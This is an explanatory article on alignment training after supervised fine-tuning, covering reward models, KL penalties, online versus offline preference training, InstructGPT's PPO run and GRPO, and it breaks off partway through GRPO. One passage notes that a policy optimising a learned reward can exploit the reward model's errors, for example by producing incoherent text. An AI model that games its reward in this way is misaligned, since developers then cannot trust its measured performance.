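# Alignment training after supervised fine-tuning: online preference training, offline preference training and parameter-efficient fine-tuning

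## What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). This pretraining produces a model that continues whatever text it receives, which makes it a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models after pretraining, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins correctly with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

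That further training is called post-training, and alignment training is the part of it that aims to make a model behave as people want. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the pretrained model to reproduce the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for much of what followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers and used around 13,000 training prompts. The SFT model followed instructions clearly better than the pretrained model, but it still lacked something that more SFT does not obviously provide.

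### What the SFT loss measures

A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the given answer, $y_t$ the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. At every position the model assigns some probability to the token that the human writer used. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11, and certainty adds nothing. Training adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the model) to bring the sum down, which means raising the probability of the written answer, one token at a time.

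That formula includes only the written answer, with no worse answer for comparison. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this the main limitation of SFT. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of the writer's token lowers the total probability of the other tokens. But the loss does not distinguish a harmless synonym from an invented fact, since the writer used neither.

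Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made the same criticism of training on human-written summaries and added two more. Training on demonstrations pushes the model to imitate all of them, including the bad ones. The model also continues only human-written text during training, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

The loss in supervised fine-tuning does not compare good answers with bad ones, so training on good answers can make bad ones more probable too. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) showed this in *ORPO* with a public Anthropic dataset in which each prompt has one answer that people chose and one that they rejected. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on the chosen answers alone and tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Both rose, and some rejected answers ended up more probable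 than the chosen ones. Part of that rise is benign, because the model was learning to write dialogue and the rejected answers are dialogue too. The size of the effect may be different in much larger models, but the loss still does not compare the two kinds of answer.

The summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues shows how much supervised fine-tuning can leave undone. They started from supervised models and trained them further on human comparisons. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. But the models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters length accounted for about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training, which still leaves a large gain.

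Several research groups argued in 2023 that SFT alone, on a small and very carefully chosen set of answers, is enough to produce a helpful assistant. Lambert interprets the later literature as showing that such shortcuts were not good enough where absolute performance matters, and that preference training remains a core stage. He also acknowledges that preference training requires more computing, data and time than SFT.

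Comparisons are also more practical to collect, because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write a perfect one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Writing the ideal answer to a delicate question is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there may be no single correct answer.

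### Turning comparisons into scores

Preference training borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The language model in training becomes the **policy**, written $\pi$. The word sounds grander than the thing, which is the probability distribution over responses that any language model already defines:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

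The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The basic unit of data is the **preference pair**, which consists of one prompt $x$ and two responses, the chosen one $y_w$ (w for "winner") and the rejected one $y_l$. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. SFT could use that answer as a target but would have to discard the other one, whereas a preference pair keeps both and records which one the user preferred.

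To train on such judgements, most methods assume that behind them lies a **reward**, a number $r(x, y)$ that expresses how good response $y$ is for prompt $x$. Nobody can observe this number directly. The usual link between the hidden scores and the visible choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

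The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Developers can then fit a **reward model**, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. They commonly take the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number. The training loss for each pair is

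$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

which shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. Here at last is a loss in which the worse answer takes part.

Only the differences between these scores affect the predicted preferences, so adding 10 to every response's score leaves the preferences unchanged. A reward of 2 therefore means nothing by itself, and Ouyang and colleagues had to pick a zero point. They chose it so that their contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

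The scores also combine the judgements of people who disagree. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

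### The objective that preference training shares

A policy trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit the reward model's mistakes, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the approach to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used a test task in which the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a text sounded. They explain that optimising this reward without any constraint would lead the policy to produce incoherent text. The classifier had learned from product reviews to tell positive text from negative, and nothing in its training taught it to give gibberish a low score.

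The standard remedy is to keep a **reference model**, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is a frozen copy, usually of the SFT model, and training charges the policy for moving away from it. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or **KL divergence**:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

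The divergence measures how much more probable the policy's responses are under the policy than under the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, taken over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. If the reference model gives each a 50% probability and the policy moves to 90% for A, the divergence is about 0.37. If the reference model gave A only 1% and the policy moves to 90%, the divergence is about 3.8. The divergence is much smaller when the policy favors an answer the reference model already gave often than when it favors one the reference model almost never gave.

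Put reward and penalty together and the result is the goal common to most preference training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and $\beta$ is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how heavily drift is penalized. Consider again the move from 1% to 90% for answer A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gain in average score makes up for the penalty if A scores at least 0.43 above B, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people prefer A about 61% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the score gap has to reach 4.3, and people would have to prefer A almost 99% of the time. So the larger $\beta$ is, the stronger the human preference must be to change what the model learned in SFT.

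The KL penalty serves more than one purpose. Stiennon and colleagues say it keeps the policy exploring when it might otherwise collapse onto a single kind of answer, and keeps outputs close to the reward model's training data, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues made the penalty part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

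The expected reward is an average over responses drawn from the policy, and the policy changes with every training step. One way to pursue the objective is therefore to have the model generate responses, score them, update the weights, and generate again. InstructGPT did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Another way is to rewrite the objective so that a fixed set of preference pairs is enough. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which aims at the same objective without generating responses during training and without a separate reward model.

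### The 2023 survey and its three headings

Wang and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab wrote their survey in the year DPO appeared, when methods were multiplying fast. They sorted the research that builds on SFT into three categories: online human preference training, offline human preference training, and "parameter-effective" training, usually called parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT).

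Wang and colleagues separated offline from online methods for a practical reason. PPO needs several models that interact during training: the policy, a behaviour policy that generates the responses, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. Each arrangement of these models has settings that someone has to tune before training is stable. Offline methods avoid this complexity. They include DPO and other methods that learn from rankings, as well as methods that express the judgement in words, for instance by labelling answers good or bad in the training text and then asking the model for a good one.

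Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) addresses a different problem from the two kinds of preference training. Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of GPU memory and, according to the survey, large instruction datasets. PEFT freezes most of the model and trains a small number of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the best-known such method, adds small trainable matrices beside the frozen ones.

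The survey's own examples under this heading are all instruction tuning, which here means SFT done with less compute, and none uses preference pairs. One, Alpaca-LoRA, reproduced Stanford's instruction-following model Alpaca on a single commercial GPU. In another, researchers applied LoRA throughout the linear layers of Meta's LLaMA. A third compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same set of instructions and found LoRA worse.

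Online and offline preference training are alternatives that differ in where the training responses come from. PEFT determines which weights change, so a developer can combine it with either of them or with plain SFT. The survey's layout could easily give readers the mistaken impression that PEFT is a third way of learning from preferences, an alternative to PPO and DPO. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, correctly describes memory-efficient fine-tuning as addressing "a different constraint from preference training".

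The field has grown since 2023, most visibly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer is correct. Lambert treats this as a stage of post-training separate from SFT and preference training. But researchers still divide methods by where the responses come from. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods into online and offline, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is organized around whether a model learns from its own responses or from responses supplied from outside.

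Suppose a developer with a limited budget has an SFT model that answers in the right format but is sometimes wrong, rude or long-winded. She could collect more demonstrations and continue with SFT, download or commission a fixed set of preference pairs, or build a reward model to score responses that her own model generates. The order of the stages is also open to experiment. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO. In each case, she also has to decide whether to update all the model's weights or only a small added set.

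## How to tell which family a method belongs to

A method's name is a poor guide to its family. DPO is the usual example of offline training, but researchers also run it on pairs that the model writes as training goes on, and then it is online. Three questions about the training run sort methods more reliably:

1. Does training generate new responses, or does it work through a set that was complete before the first update?
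2. Who or what judges the responses? It may be people, a reward model, an automatic checker or another language model acting as a teacher.
3. Which weights change?

A method is offline if the developer could have stored every response and judgement before training began, and online if training needs new responses from the current model. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes both as versions of a single loop that differ in where the data comes from. At each step, online methods sample responses from the current model and collect feedback on them, while offline methods read a batch from a stored dataset. In both cases, an algorithm then uses the responses and feedback to update the model.

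This is why DPO can be either online or offline. Its loss needs two responses to one prompt and a judgment of which is better, and the calculation is the same whether the pair is old or new. However, online algorithms tend to need more computing, according to *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), because they sample responses and train an extra reward model.

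Whether a method is online or offline doesn't depend on which weights it trains. A model with LoRA matrices still assigns a probability to every response, so a developer can sample new responses from it and run PPO, or compute the probabilities of stored responses and run DPO. In both cases the loss is the same as in full training, but training updates only the LoRA matrices.

### Who judges in online training

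Despite its name, online preference training rarely has people rate answers as the model writes them, because that would be far too slow. A run of 1,000 steps, with 500 prompts per step and two responses per prompt, would need half a million human comparisons, and the training computers would sit idle until each batch came back.

A learned model usually judges the responses. In the dominant form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model labels the responses that the policy generates, according to *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024). People compare responses earlier, to provide training data for the reward model. Even the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots that gave RLHF its shape used human judgements indirectly. According to Winata and colleagues, annotators compared segments of the policy's behaviour, the researchers fitted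 a reward function to those comparisons, and the policy learned from the fitted reward.

A language model can also replace the annotator. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024), the current policy generates two responses at each step and a second language model picks the better one. A loss such as DPO's then updates the policy, without a separate reward model. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) keeps the AI judge but has it assign a numerical reward instead of choosing between two responses.

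Some researchers use "online" more strictly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition for language models, and that some work classes RLHF as offline if the reward model stays fixed, on the grounds that a static model cannot keep representing the environment. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) lists PPO among the algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, in a discussion of services that store feedback, train on it and redeploy the model periodically.

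In both usages, "online" depends on whether the judgements are up to date. That matters, but it is clearer to record it as a property of the judge and use "online" to describe the responses.

### Fixed datasets and off-policy responses

The terms on-policy and off-policy are easy to confuse with online and offline. A response is on-policy if the current policy wrote it and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, including a person, another model or an earlier version of the policy. Zhao and colleagues use "online" and "offline" to describe whether the dataset stays fixed, and "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe where the responses came from.

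In practice online training mostly uses on-policy responses and offline training mostly uses off-policy ones, which is why the terms blur. They can still come apart:

| | The current policy wrote the responses (on-policy) | Someone or something else wrote them (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| **The dataset is fixed (offline)** | Responses sampled once from the SFT model, at the very first update | The same responses at every later update; a public dataset written by other models |
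| **Training adds new responses (online)** | RLHF that generates, scores and updates in strict turn | A loop that replays old responses, or whose generator lags behind the model in training |

The top left cell is almost empty. A fixed dataset that a developer samples from her own SFT model is on-policy at first, because the policy and the SFT model are still identical. The first update changes the policy but not the dataset, so Gao and colleagues count responses from the starting model as off-policy at every later step.

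The mismatch between stored responses and the policy's current output grows as training moves the policy away from the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives answer A to a prompt half the time and answer B the other half, and the developer stores 1,000 responses, about 500 of each. If training brings the policy to 90% for A, a new sample of 1,000 would contain about 900 As and 100 Bs, but half the stored responses would still be B. The stored set would also lack examples of any new mistakes the policy had picked up during training. Guo and colleagues add that the responses in preference datasets often come from a different model, so the mismatch exists before training starts.

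Many methods belong in the bottom right cell. Even ordinary PPO partly belongs there, because it makes several updates from each batch of responses, and the first update already changes the policy. Researchers still call PPO on-policy because the batch is so recent. Alternating between generating and learning is computationally inefficient, so Noukhovitch and colleagues deliberately run both at the same time, and the policy learns from responses that a slightly older version of it generated.

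Large training systems often end up off-policy even when their designers don't want it. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) gives two causes. The program that generates responses may use older weights than the program that trains the model. Even with identical weights, the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same text because they do the arithmetic differently.

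The usual correction is importance weighting, which multiplies a response's effect on training by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the current policy and 0.5 under the older one gets a weight of 1.2. These ratios multiply over a whole response, so a ratio of 1.02 on each of 500 tokens gives a weight of about 20,000, and that one response can outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers clip such weights or discard the responses.

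Ritter and colleagues drop the importance weights. Their method, OAPL, measures the KL penalty from the lagging generator instead of from a frozen SFT model, and fits the policy to the rewards with a regression that does not require on-policy responses. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weighting. In coding, it matched or outperformed DeepCoder, a publicly available model, with about a third as many generated responses, even though the generator was at times 400 updates behind. However, the mathematics comparison uses the best accuracy that each of three runs reached, and correctness is easy to check in both domains. A learned reward model might be less reliable on stale responses. The result still shows that online training can work when it is heavily off-policy, so a method can be online without being on-policy.

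### Sorting particular methods

The table shows the answers to the three questions for eleven methods. "Open" in the weights column means the method leaves the choice to the developer.

| Method | New responses during training? | Judge | Weights | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human-written answers | No | None; the writers supply the target | Open | Offline, but not preference training |
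| Alpaca-LoRA | No | None; a fixed instruction set supplies the target | LoRA matrices | SFT combined with PEFT |
| DPO on a public preference dataset | No | People or an AI model, beforehand | Open | Offline |
| RRHF | No; developers gather them beforehand | A ranking by human preference | Open | Offline |
| RLHF with PPO | Yes | Reward model | Open | Online |
| Online AI feedback | Yes, at each step | Another language model | Open | Online |
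| RAFT | Yes, batch by batch | Reward model | Open | Online; offline if it samples only once |
| DPO with regenerated pairs | Yes, at intervals | Reward model, language model or the policy itself | Open | Offline within a round, online across rounds |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Yes | Automatic checker | Open | Online, without human preferences |
| Distillation on the teacher's outputs | No | The teacher writes the target | Open | Offline, but not preference training |
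| Distillation on the student's outputs | Yes | Teacher | Open | Online, but not preference training |

The weights column is nearly uniform because Alpaca-LoRA is the only method in the table whose definition specifies which weights are trained. If any other method were trained with LoRA matrices, its "Where it belongs" entry would stay the same except for the added words "combined with PEFT".

RAFT, which uses a reward model to select the best responses for further SFT, is hard to classify because published descriptions of it differ. Wang and colleagues describe the current model as writing the responses, and they classify RAFT as online. They say it can also run offline, with the top-ranked examples from each batch added to a growing global set. That variant is still online by the test of new responses, because the set keeps growing during training, though its older examples become off-policy.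 *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) instead describes RAFT as sampling from the SFT model. If a developer does that only once, before training, the method is offline.

The surveys also disagree about RRHF, which trains a model to rank several responses in the order people prefer. Wang and colleagues class it as offline, while Winata and colleagues class it as online. The offline label better fits Winata and colleagues' own description, in which RRHF collects responses from the model itself, other models and human experts before training starts.

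Whether DPO with regenerated pairs counts as online or offline depends on how often the pairs are regenerated. Many papers call this method iterative DPO. In each round, the policy writes new responses, a judge turns them into preference pairs, and DPO trains on the pairs. Winata and colleagues note that with a single example per round, this is essentially online DPO, except that the reference model may differ. They call it a hybrid when the rounds are larger. There is no sharp boundary, but a run that regenerates its pairs twice is closer to offline training than one that does so a thousand times.

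Training with verifiable rewards is hard to place under the 2023 headings. In a typical run, the policy writes solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and an algorithm such as GRPO uses the results to update the policy. The training is online because the policy keeps writing new responses, but it doesn't use anyone's preferences, and Wang and colleagues' heading is "online human preference training". Zhao and colleagues group such training with RLHF because the policy writes the responses in both, while Lambert makes it a separate stage because the reward comes from a different source. These classifications are compatible because they use different criteria. Training with a checker can also be offline, as when a developer checks a batch of solutions once and uses the correct ones for ordinary SFT.

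Distillation means training one model, the student, with the help of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them, which is SFT on machine-written answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes first, and the teacher then supplies targets, critiques or corrections. Suppose the student writes that 17 × 6 is 92. A capable teacher's own solutions would rarely contain that mistake, so training on them would give the student almost no practice at recovering from it. With on-policy distillation, the teacher can mark the error or show how to recover from it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a teacher can help with either on-policy or off-policy learning, so distillation is not a third source of responses.

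A method that learns from a teacher model counts as preference training only if the teacher compares responses, as the second language model does in online AI feedback. If the teacher only supplies the next token, the method is not preference training.

### What other surveys sort by

Later surveys classify methods differently than Wang and colleagues do. One example that shows the differences is a developer who trains LoRA matrices with DPO, uses the policy to generate new response pairs after each round, and uses another language model to judge them.

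Winata and colleagues would classify this run as an online method, in the online DPO group. They also sort methods by modality (text, speech or images), by language and by whether the reward applies to a whole response or to single tokens. A developer can quickly see from their main division, between online and offline methods, whether she needs a system for generating responses during training. But they distinguish on-policy from off-policy only within the online group, so their scheme doesn't separate an offline dataset written by the developer's own SFT model from one written by GPT-4.

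Gao and colleagues decline to sort algorithms by online and offline at all. They break each method into model, data, feedback and algorithm, so the test case becomes policy-written data, feedback from a language model and a pair-wise algorithm. Their argument is that reinforcement learning and SFT-style methods make the same kind of update, which in simplified form is

$$\delta \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

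The gradient, $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, is the change in the weights that makes response $y$ more probable. The coefficient $\delta$ sets the direction and size of the step, and it depends on the algorithm, the data and the feedback. For example, a method that discards wrong answers gives them a coefficient of zero. Writing a method this way makes it easy to see which parts a developer could swap.

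The headings fit some methods less well. Gao and colleagues sort algorithms by how many responses an update compares. They classify GRPO as list-wise because it scores each response against a group, but acknowledge in an appendix that its loss then treats the responses one at a time. They define "online" by when the feedback arrives, so a fixed set of responses that a reward model scores during training would count as online, even though the policy generates no new responses. They regard such cases as rare.

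Zhao and colleagues sort methods by who wrote the responses, and they place online preference training, including the test case, between their two main groups. Their scheme shows which mistakes training can correct. Off-policy responses can introduce a way of solving a problem that the model would hardly ever try, but they may never include the model's own characteristic errors. On-policy responses contain those errors but offer little help with a solution that the model never attempts. The scheme's drawback is that it groups very different data together. A dataset bought two years ago and a response that the policy wrote five updates ago are both off-policy, though the developer can replace the response at the next step and has to keep the dataset. Zhao and colleagues present their labels as a method's dominant tendency, not as fixed categories.

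The test case trains only LoRA matrices. None of these three schemes has a category for that, but Wang and colleagues' older survey covers it under its PEFT heading.

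## Training online against a reward model

InstructGPT dates from 2022, but it is still the easiest place to see a whole online training run, because Ouyang and colleagues published almost every number needed to follow it. Most later methods keep its loop and leave parts out. Starting from an SFT model, the loop goes like this:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt and have people compare them.
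2. Train a reward model on the comparisons.
3. Sample new responses from the policy.
4. Score each response with the reward model.
5. Subtract a KL penalty for drift from the reference model.
6. Update the policy so that responses with a high net reward become more probable.
7. Return to step 3, and occasionally to step 1.

People take part only in step 1. The prompts that OpenAI used for steps 3 to 6 had no human labels. OpenAI later repeated step 1 with responses from partly trained policies, but most of its comparisons were between responses from SFT models.

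### Fitting the reward model

The comparisons covered about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths written by customers of OpenAI's API and the rest by contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. Ranking gathers pairs efficiently, since ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, though. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted during the first pass. They fixed this by keeping the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the pairwise loss over them:

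$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses in the ranking, and the sum runs over all its pairs. Suppose a contractor ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5. The pair A–B adds 0.37 to the sum and A–C adds 0.47. The reward model has B–C in the wrong order, so that pair adds 0.85, half of the total, and has the largest effect on the update. Grouping the pairs by ranking also saves computation, because the reward model processes each response once per update instead of once per pair.

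To test how well reward models predict preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72% of the time and those of the group left out just under 70% of the time. Labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller's choice did. However, these figures are averages over ordinary responses, and the models may be less accurate on the unusual responses that the policy learns to produce during training.

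OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and the next stage would have needed far more compute.

### The reward for one response

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy generated 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. Each of the 500 rounds consisted of generating a batch of 512 responses, scoring them and updating the policy.

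The reward for each response is the reward model's score less the KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. If a 200-token answer scores 1.5 and training has made each of its tokens about 10% more probable than under the SFT model, the log of the probability ratio is about 0.1 per token, which adds up to about 20 over the whole answer. The penalty is then about $0.02 \times 20 = 0.4$, which lowers the reward to about 1.1.

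In practice, the penalty applies at each token as the policy generates it, while the reward model gives a single score at the end. In a 200-token response, some tokens were surely better choices than others, but the single score doesn't show which.

### How PPO updates the policy

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of choices that turned out well and lower the probability of choices that turned out badly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the direction in which to change the weights. In the notation for language models it is

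$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \hat{A}_t\big]$$

The gradient points towards weights that make token $y_t$ more probable. The **advantage** $\hat{A}_t$ determines whether the update moves the weights in that direction or the opposite one, and how far. It is the reward that followed the token minus the reward expected at that point.

The subtraction matters because prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose answers to an easy prompt score around 3 and answers to a hard one around −1. If training used the raw score, it would make even the worst answers to the easy prompt more likely and even the best answers to the hard one less likely. These effects would cancel out over enough samples, but a batch of 512 is too small for that.

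PPO gets its expected rewards from a **value model**, a second network that uses the prompt and the response so far to predict future reward. OpenAI initialized it as a copy of the reward model. Training typically reduces the squared difference between the value model's prediction and an estimate based on the rewards that followed.

Because the value model predicts the reward from partial responses, it can also help locate a mistake. Suppose the policy writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The value model might predict a reward of 0.8 before the last word and −0.5 after it. The drop of 1.3 occurs at "Sydney", so that word gets most of the blame, and the harmless words before it get little. In practice, PPO blends these step-by-step changes in predicted reward with the reward at the end of the response. The changes are less noisy than the final reward but are affected by the value model's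 errors.

PPO also reuses data. OpenAI split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and made one update from each. To track how far the policy has moved since it wrote the responses, PPO uses the **probability ratio**

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is 1 at the first update and moves away from 1 afterwards. The quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over tokens, is

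$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range by the nearest end of the range. OpenAI used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

If a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it and its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12 and is flat above that, so the token adds no gradient to raise it further in this batch. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.08 and is flat below that. Updates for other tokens can also move a probability in the wrong direction, for example lowering it to 0.07 when the advantage is positive. Clipping alone would make the objective flat there too, and the token would add no gradient to raise its probability again. The objective therefore uses the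 minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, which in this case is the unclipped term, so the gradient remains. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound, because it ignores a change in the probability ratio only when that change would improve the objective.

PPO's clipping limits the incentive in the objective to move the policy further, but it does not bound the probability ratio or the KL divergence, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out. Clipping is therefore a weaker constraint than the limit on policy change per batch that it is often described as. All tokens share the same weights, so an update made for one token changes the probabilities of others, whose ratios can end up well outside the clipping range. Clipping also concerns only the distance from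 the policy of a few updates ago, and a separate penalty discourages drift from the SFT model.

### Four models in memory

A PPO run needs four models at once. The table shows their sizes in the largest InstructGPT run and a rough estimate of the memory each one takes. OpenAI used 16-bit weights with 32-bit copies, and the Adam optimiser, which stores two more numbers per parameter. With this setup, a model in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2.

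| Model | What it does | Do its weights change? | Parameters | Rough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | 175 billion | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No | 175 billion | 350 GB |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | 6 billion | 12 GB |
| Value model | Predicts the reward from a partial response | Yes | 6 billion | 96 GB |

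Training does not require a separate copy of the policy that generated the batch, because that policy's token probabilities can be stored with the responses.

The value model takes little memory here only because OpenAI kept it small. If all four models had 7 billion parameters each, the policy and the value model would take 112 GB each and the two frozen models 14 GB each, so the value model would account for 44% of the total. The developer would also have a second network whose training can go wrong.

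### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time over those of GPT-3, the pretrained model of the same size. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In the result that became famous, labellers also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Those comparisons include the effect of SFT as well as that of reinforcement learning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model better measures what steps 2 to 6 added, and labellers preferred InstructGPT's outputs about 73% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt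 asked for respectful language, InstructGPT's outputs were about a quarter less toxic than GPT-3's. They were no less toxic without that instruction, and InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3.

All this took little compute compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning run for the largest model used about twelve times as much compute as its SFT, but less than 2% as much as GPT-3's pretraining.

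Training with PPO made the models worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an "alignment tax". They tried a heavier KL penalty to hold the policy closer to where it started, but the reward fell a good deal and scores on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, never fully recovered. Mixing in next-token training on pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for every response, worked better. It reversed most of the decline with little effect on labellers' preferences, and OpenAI used it to train the models it called InstructGPT.

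The KL penalty did not preserve all of the SFT model's abilities because it penalizes changes in the model's probabilities only on the training prompts, which included few reading tests.

### GRPO and RLOO: a baseline without a value model

The value model exists to say what reward to expect. There is a cruder way to find out, which is to sample several responses to the same prompt and take their average. This is the idea behind group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical problems. For a group of responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

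$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose the policy generates four responses to a prompt and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so the advantages are about +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the first response more probable and the last two less probable, while the second has no effect.

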